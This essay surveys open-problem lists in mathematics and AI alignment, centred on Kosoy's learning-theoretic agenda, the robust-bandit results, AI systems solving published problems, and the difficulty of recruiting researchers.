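Jaffe and Quinn also feared that readers would stop trusting a literature that mixed proofs with guesses. They pointed to the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation and took a long time to recover. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the time, thought they put too much weight on written proofs. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians establish what is true mostly by thinking critically and talking to one another. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The experts were right about the strategy, but they needed the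 written details to discover a gap in the proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year.

In a young theory, a correct proof can also lose its value when a definition changes, and Kosoy expects ADAM's definition to change. Readers can tell from the word "conjecture" that a claim is unproved, but not that its terms are provisional, so a newcomer choosing a problem needs to be told that too.

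Thurston's own career shows that a field can suffer even when the theorems are correct. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and he proved major results faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering it. He thought it still had interesting questions. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) recounts that he was sorry people had left, and that he had called for more work on foliations in the same paper that supposedly ended the subject.

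Thurston blamed his papers, which relied on background that the young field had never standardized and so were very hard for newcomers to read. He also blamed his assumption that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure and proved this for a large class. But he put most of his effort into explaining the concepts, sent course notes to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew how to prove. He wrote that this "left room for many other people to pick up credit", and a thriving field grew around the work. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the full conjecture by a different method. Thurston had expected that extending his own proof would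 not be enough.

Jaffe and Quinn had cited the same work as a cautionary tale, because Thurston never fully published his proof and many investigators found this an obstacle. Both accounts could be accurate. People who could talk to Thurston had ways of checking what he knew, but Gray noted that mathematicians far from the main centres lack such help. Most of Kosoy's readers also lack it, since they read her work on a website.

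Kosoy has avoided one of Thurston's mistakes with foliations by leaving plenty for others to prove. The other mistake is a greater risk for her, since Matolcsi's difficulties with infra-Bayesianism closely resemble Thurston's account of why students gave up on foliations. The comparison with Thurston's later success is also limited. He had already proved a hard theorem with his concepts, so students had good reason to think them worth learning, whereas Kosoy often asks people to learn a definition before anyone knows whether it will lead to strong results.

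### Other lists in alignment

In 2025 Joar Skalse, another alignment theorist, published a list of open problems in theoretical reward learning, which studies when and how well an AI system can infer what people want from data such as their choices. Like Kosoy's, his problems come from one researcher with a particular theory, so they share a vocabulary and a solution to one may help with another.

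The organisers of ODYSSEY sought a wider range of problems. ILIAD, which runs the conference, described it as a five-day meeting of more than 100 people on alignment "with a mathematical focus". In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked a mailing list for problems to present there, whether specific or broad. The organisers already had technical and conceptual questions from the Alignment Research Center and research directions from a group working on causal incentives. A collection like this gives newcomers more choice, but they may have to learn a new set of definitions for each problem.

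In one reply to Kumar, Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification, distinguished between approaches that a researcher has had no time to try and true open problems, for which solvers must find their own approach. Dougherty also offered an unfinished formal definition of programs that carry no hidden messages, but admitted having no example of an ordinary message that could get through the "covert channel" it described. Such an example would be a good early test of the definition.

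### Machines as solvers

AI systems can now attempt published problems in large numbers. Their most famous success so far on an Erdős problem concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs, or just under two per point. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow much faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with tools from algebraic number theory. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine. Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the model's result. OpenAI then reported ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

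AI has also answered a question from COLT. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Open Problem: Monotonicity of Learning*, asked to what extent a learning algorithm improves, on average, with every additional example. One case they left open was fitting a bell curve with a known centre and an unknown width. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro proved the standard method always improves in this case. The paper's formula gives an expected error of 0.82 after three observations, 0.36 after four and 0.23 after five, so each observation helps less than the one before. Sellke and Yin asked simple follow-up questions, such as what happens in higher dimensions, and checked and edited the proofs. They found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that didn't affect the rest.

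With solvers this fast, an out-of-date list leads people to waste effort. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI solution to Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. A team led by Google DeepMind then tried 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's site. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

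Checking is easiest when the answer is an object that a program can test. Epoch AI, a research group, has built a collection of open problems on this principle, with 50 problems by the end of July 2026. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem in the collection that AI solved, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts.

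Epoch AI removed two problems because its checking programs might not have recognized a correct solution. It also had to revise its rules on credit after people and AI solved a problem about a structure called the Mathieu group M23. One author said that separating the human and AI contributions would be practically impossible. Epoch AI first credited the humans, and a month later it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

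Answers to most of Kosoy's questions would be harder to check in this way. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so none could reliably score a policy proposed as an answer to Direction 17.4. A computer could check a formal proof instead, but someone would first have to translate her definitions into a formal language. The need for this translation affects which problems researchers try to solve by machine. Another DeepMind team chose only Erdős problems that people had already formalized. It tried 353 open problems and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

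Collecting problems has become easy too. *ConjectureBench* describes how the company Bespoke Labs gathered 14,865 of them in July 2026, in what it called a two-day sprint. That averages about one every 12 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge which are worth solving. The company links each problem to its source and asks solvers to submit any validation they have. Finding readers is harder. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

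Even specialists find it difficult to select problems. Epoch AI, for example, dropped one problem from its much smaller collection after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right, and another because it was not notable enough. A similar mistake in Kosoy's agenda would be to have a machine prove a long series of theorems about a definition before anyone had decided whether the definition was the right one.

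## Which problems were solved, and by whom?

The problems about robust bandits have the longest series of answers, and they started from Kosoy's master's thesis. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she listed that work as a forthcoming paper and proposed four extensions, Directions 3.1 to 3.4. The paper appeared in 2024, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research published it in 2025. Kosoy proved that for a large class of robust bandits, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about √T. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000, or a thousandth of a point per round. She did not give a fast way to compute the learner's choices. She valued the result mainly because it made her more confident that infra-Bayesianism was viable.

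### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In Direction 3.1, Kosoy asked for an extension to reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situation the agent faces next. She suggested looking for a result that includes earlier work by Tian and colleagues as a special case. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) found such a result for tasks divided into episodes. They treat a whole plan for an episode as one option and everything that happens in the episode as its outcome, so the theory of bandits applies.

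Appel and Kosoy compare the learner's reward with the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. A more common standard is the best action in hindsight, but Tian and colleagues had found environments where regret by that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

With S states, A actions, T episodes and H steps per episode, the two regret bounds are, up to constants and logarithms:

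Tian and colleagues: H² × (SAT²)^(1/3)

Appel and Kosoy: H × √(S³AT)

For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the older bound is about 3.7 million and the newer one is about 0.7 million. But the newer bound grows faster with the number of states, so with 100 states it becomes smaller than the older one only after about 500 million episodes.

The same paper dealt with Direction 3.2. Kosoy had wanted an infra-Bayesian version of the eluder dimension, a number that measures how hard a hypothesis class is to learn. She and Appel instead adapted the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues, an outcome she considers even better. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much reward an agent can still lose under hypotheses that its next actions would barely distinguish from its current beliefs. The upper and lower regret bounds they derive from it don't match, but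 they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve √T regret in reinforcement learning.

### The computational problem

Direction 3.3 was the single phrase about the computational complexity of learning. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) answered it for one family of problems in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They first had to define an efficient learner as one whose running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, T, and in the length of the problem's description, and whose regret grows no faster than T^(1−α) for some fixed α above zero. Without the limit on regret, a very slow learner could qualify by postponing its long calculations until T was large enough for their running time to count as polynomial.

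At the start of the game, an adversary chooses the true hypothesis from a class the learner knows. In each round, the learner picks an option, called an arm, and the adversary then picks any probability distribution the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects a reward.

In the linear case that Kosoy and Pathak solve, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Suppose the learner chooses x between −1 and 1, then sees a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1 and earns y₁ + y₂. The true hypothesis requires only that y₁ average 0.6x. At x = 1, y₁ averages 0.6, and the adversary can make y₂ average as low as −0.8, the lowest value the disc allows. The guaranteed average reward is therefore −0.2 a round,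 which is the best available. At x = 0, the guarantee is only −1.

The set of solutions to the equations must also do more than touch the edge of the ball of outcomes. If y₁ had to average exactly x, setting the dial x to 1 would force y₂ to be 0. But a learner that estimated y₁ at 0.99 would think y₂ could be as low as −0.14, so a small error in the equation would cause a much larger error in the predicted reward.

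### How the learner works

The learner combines each arm and outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true equations confine the average of w to a flat subspace, which in the example is the set where y₁ = 0.6x. Without noise, every new observation would reveal one more direction of this subspace. With noise no direction is certain, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid,

E = { w : wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1 },

which starts as a tiny ball and stretches in the directions that the data support. The adversary may never use some directions of the true subspace, but then the learner doesn't need to know about them.

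Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm plays the same arm throughout each block of n rounds. It chooses the arm by using the ellipsoid to predict which average outcomes are possible. If it finds no possible outcome for some arm, it plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst case is best. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. If the average vector w̄ lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄.

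Every stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. A block that ends in a stretch can lose up to about n points. Any other block loses about 1/√n per round, or √n in total, and there are about T/n of these. The total regret is therefore about

n log n + T/√n.

Ignoring logarithms, the best block length for T rounds is n = T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) as well. In a million rounds, the learner would play 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and lose about 100 points in each ordinary block, or about 10,000 in total.

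The fixed length is wasteful, because a few outcomes may already show that an arm is behaving unexpectedly. The second algorithm therefore checks after every round. It measures how far an outcome is from what it has learned by p = wᵀV⁻¹w, and chooses the arm x that attains

max over x of ( min over y of [ r(x, y) + λp ] ),

where r is the reward. All outcomes in the ball now count, but the less plausible ones carry a penalty. The block ends as soon as the number of rounds in it, multiplied by p for the average outcome so far, reaches 1. If p stays at 0.5, that takes two rounds, and if p stays at 0.0001, it takes 10,000.

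A block of n rounds now adds about λ + n/λ to the regret, and the number of blocks grows only like log T. The total is about λ log T + T/λ, so setting λ to √T gives regret of about √T. Over a million rounds that is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the first algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, for which the lowest achievable regret is known to be about √T.

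Finding the best arm is still difficult because it means maximizing over arms while minimizing over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. They then apply a 2016 theorem by Daniel Bienstock, which gives a fast approximate solution to quadratic problems with a fixed number of constraints.

### Where fast learning stops

Small changes to the linear case make learning NP-hard, which means that a fast learning algorithm would also give fast solutions to many problems with no known fast solution. In the table, a simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and a polytope is any solid with flat faces.

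| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Fast learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Arm, outcome and hypothesis multiplied together | NP-hard |

The fourth row is a serious restriction because the probabilities of an experiment with finitely many results form a simplex, so the fast algorithm doesn't cover one of the most natural cases. In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

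Their paper ends with new open problems: which other hypothesis classes have fast learners, and whether some natural set of oracles (subroutines that solve a hard step without adding to the running time) would guarantee a fast learner. They also hope their techniques will produce fast algorithms for Appel and Kosoy's wider setting. Kosoy has not marked as answered Direction 3.4, which concerns hypotheses more general than credal sets.

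AI contributed to the solution. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they held many brainstorming sessions with GPT 5.6 and later GPT 6 over a few months. They proved most of the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound themselves, with some help from GPT in finding literature. GPT 6 Astra then used their accumulated notes to improve the bound to √T, the best possible rate. Models also drafted the appendix from notes containing proofs, and Kosoy and Pathak revised it over several rounds. The T^(2/3) algorithm already met their definition of efficiency, so they had shown that a fast learner exists for this family before the model improved the bound.

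### Work on other directions

Two scholars whom Kosoy mentored in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, published work on the agenda in 2024. Ali Cataltepe worked on string machines, a way to build automata and other simple computers from diagrams. Kosoy had asked in Direction 1.2 how much such machines can compute, and she links to Cataltepe's method of accounting for running time as an "initial foray" into that question.

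Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) opened a new line of research. Gabor expanded Kosoy's draft of her own idea into a more accessible account for people looking for a research direction. The paper argues that infra-Bayesian agents in a repeated game will in effect haggle, and that with two players this usually leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome. Direction 14 has the same goal, but the paper doesn't settle the conjecture about logit equilibria there.

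*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) also introduced a new learning setting. The paper came out of Kosoy's work on Direction 1, the search for a language that can describe a complicated world without making planning too slow. The learner predicts a set of labels, as when a messaging app offers several emojis. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

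Kosoy gives an example in which every context allows both 0 and 1, except for one unknown context that allows only 1. If the learner predicts both labels there, it makes a mistake without finding out, because the 1 it sees is consistent with its prediction. With 1,000 contexts, a learner may have to make 999 mistakes, whereas in ordinary online learning about ten are enough to pick out one of 1,000 hypotheses. Kosoy proved that for any hypothesis class, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. Direction 1 itself remained open.

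Kosoy's 2026 papers on predicting sequences address a similar difficulty. *Stringological sequence prediction I* replaces the general programs that AIXI considers with simpler ones that can only join pieces they have already built. For example, such a program can double "01" 20 times, producing more than two million symbols with about 20 instructions. If the shortest such program for a sequence of n symbols has m instructions, Kosoy's algorithm makes on the order of m log n mistakes when predicting the sequence. For the example above, that is a few hundred mistakes, ignoring constants.

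In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) extends this to a richer kind of pattern but cannot guarantee that the predictor needs little memory. She left open whether such a guarantee is possible. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) continues with a trade-off between efficiency and the range of patterns covered.

Kosoy has also proposed her own solution to the monotonicity problem, which had prevented physicalist agents from assigning negative value to a computation. In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she called that problem by far the biggest issue with the framework.

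A group that did not include Kosoy ran the first experiments. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. Fourteen participants in the SPAR research programme worked on it with a mentor, Paul Rapoport. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents under uncertainty with no known probabilities. Since the agent chooses actions by their worst case, this result mostly confirms that the implementation works.

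They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either one closed box or that box and another containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned to take only the closed box. Aryal and colleagues tested only problems without changing states, so their work is a new line of research and does not settle any of the directions on reinforcement learning.

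### How people came to the problems

In September 2022, ALTER, where Kosoy is director of AI research, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. The eight topics included conjectures about cooperation and the theory of traps. An entry needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. Kosoy mainly wanted to find people to hire, and she promised no mentoring because she was looking for researchers who could work with little guidance. The contest received one entry, which was not good enough to win the prize.

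The terms may partly explain this. Each topic was a whole research area, so an outsider had to learn the theory, find a manageable problem and produce something like a publishable paper. Unsuccessful attempts were not paid. MATS scholars had Kosoy's help with all of this work. According to *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023), one member of her Winter 2022 group later took a long-term position working on the agenda.

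Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a paid summer programme for two to four people. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs and required all of them to have experience proving original theorems. Vinayak Pathak commented that applying took a lot of time and asked to see the project list first, and Kosoy added examples. She described interest as "modest", and the programme fell through for lack of funding. By 2026 Pathak was at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which Kosoy leads, and had written the bandit paper with her. Kosoy also offered mentoring in 2026 through the PIBBSS summer fellowship.

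In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that open problems still outnumbered researchers and that "the number of (competent) researchers is still the bottleneck". The necessary background is demanding. Her *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List* begins with eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science, though she often recommends only selected chapters. Money was also scarce. When CORAL consisted only of Kosoy and Appel, she asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher. The appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing. Kosoy and Appel had spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

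Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about whether AI should fill the gap. One wrote that few people were thinking about what large numbers of automated alignment researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. Another liked the agenda but thought that safety work in the AIXI setting was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. The √T result partly supports the first reviewer, since GPT 6 Astra made real progress on one of Kosoy's problems. But the model had unusually good conditions, with precise definitions, a working algorithm to improve and a known limit to aim for.
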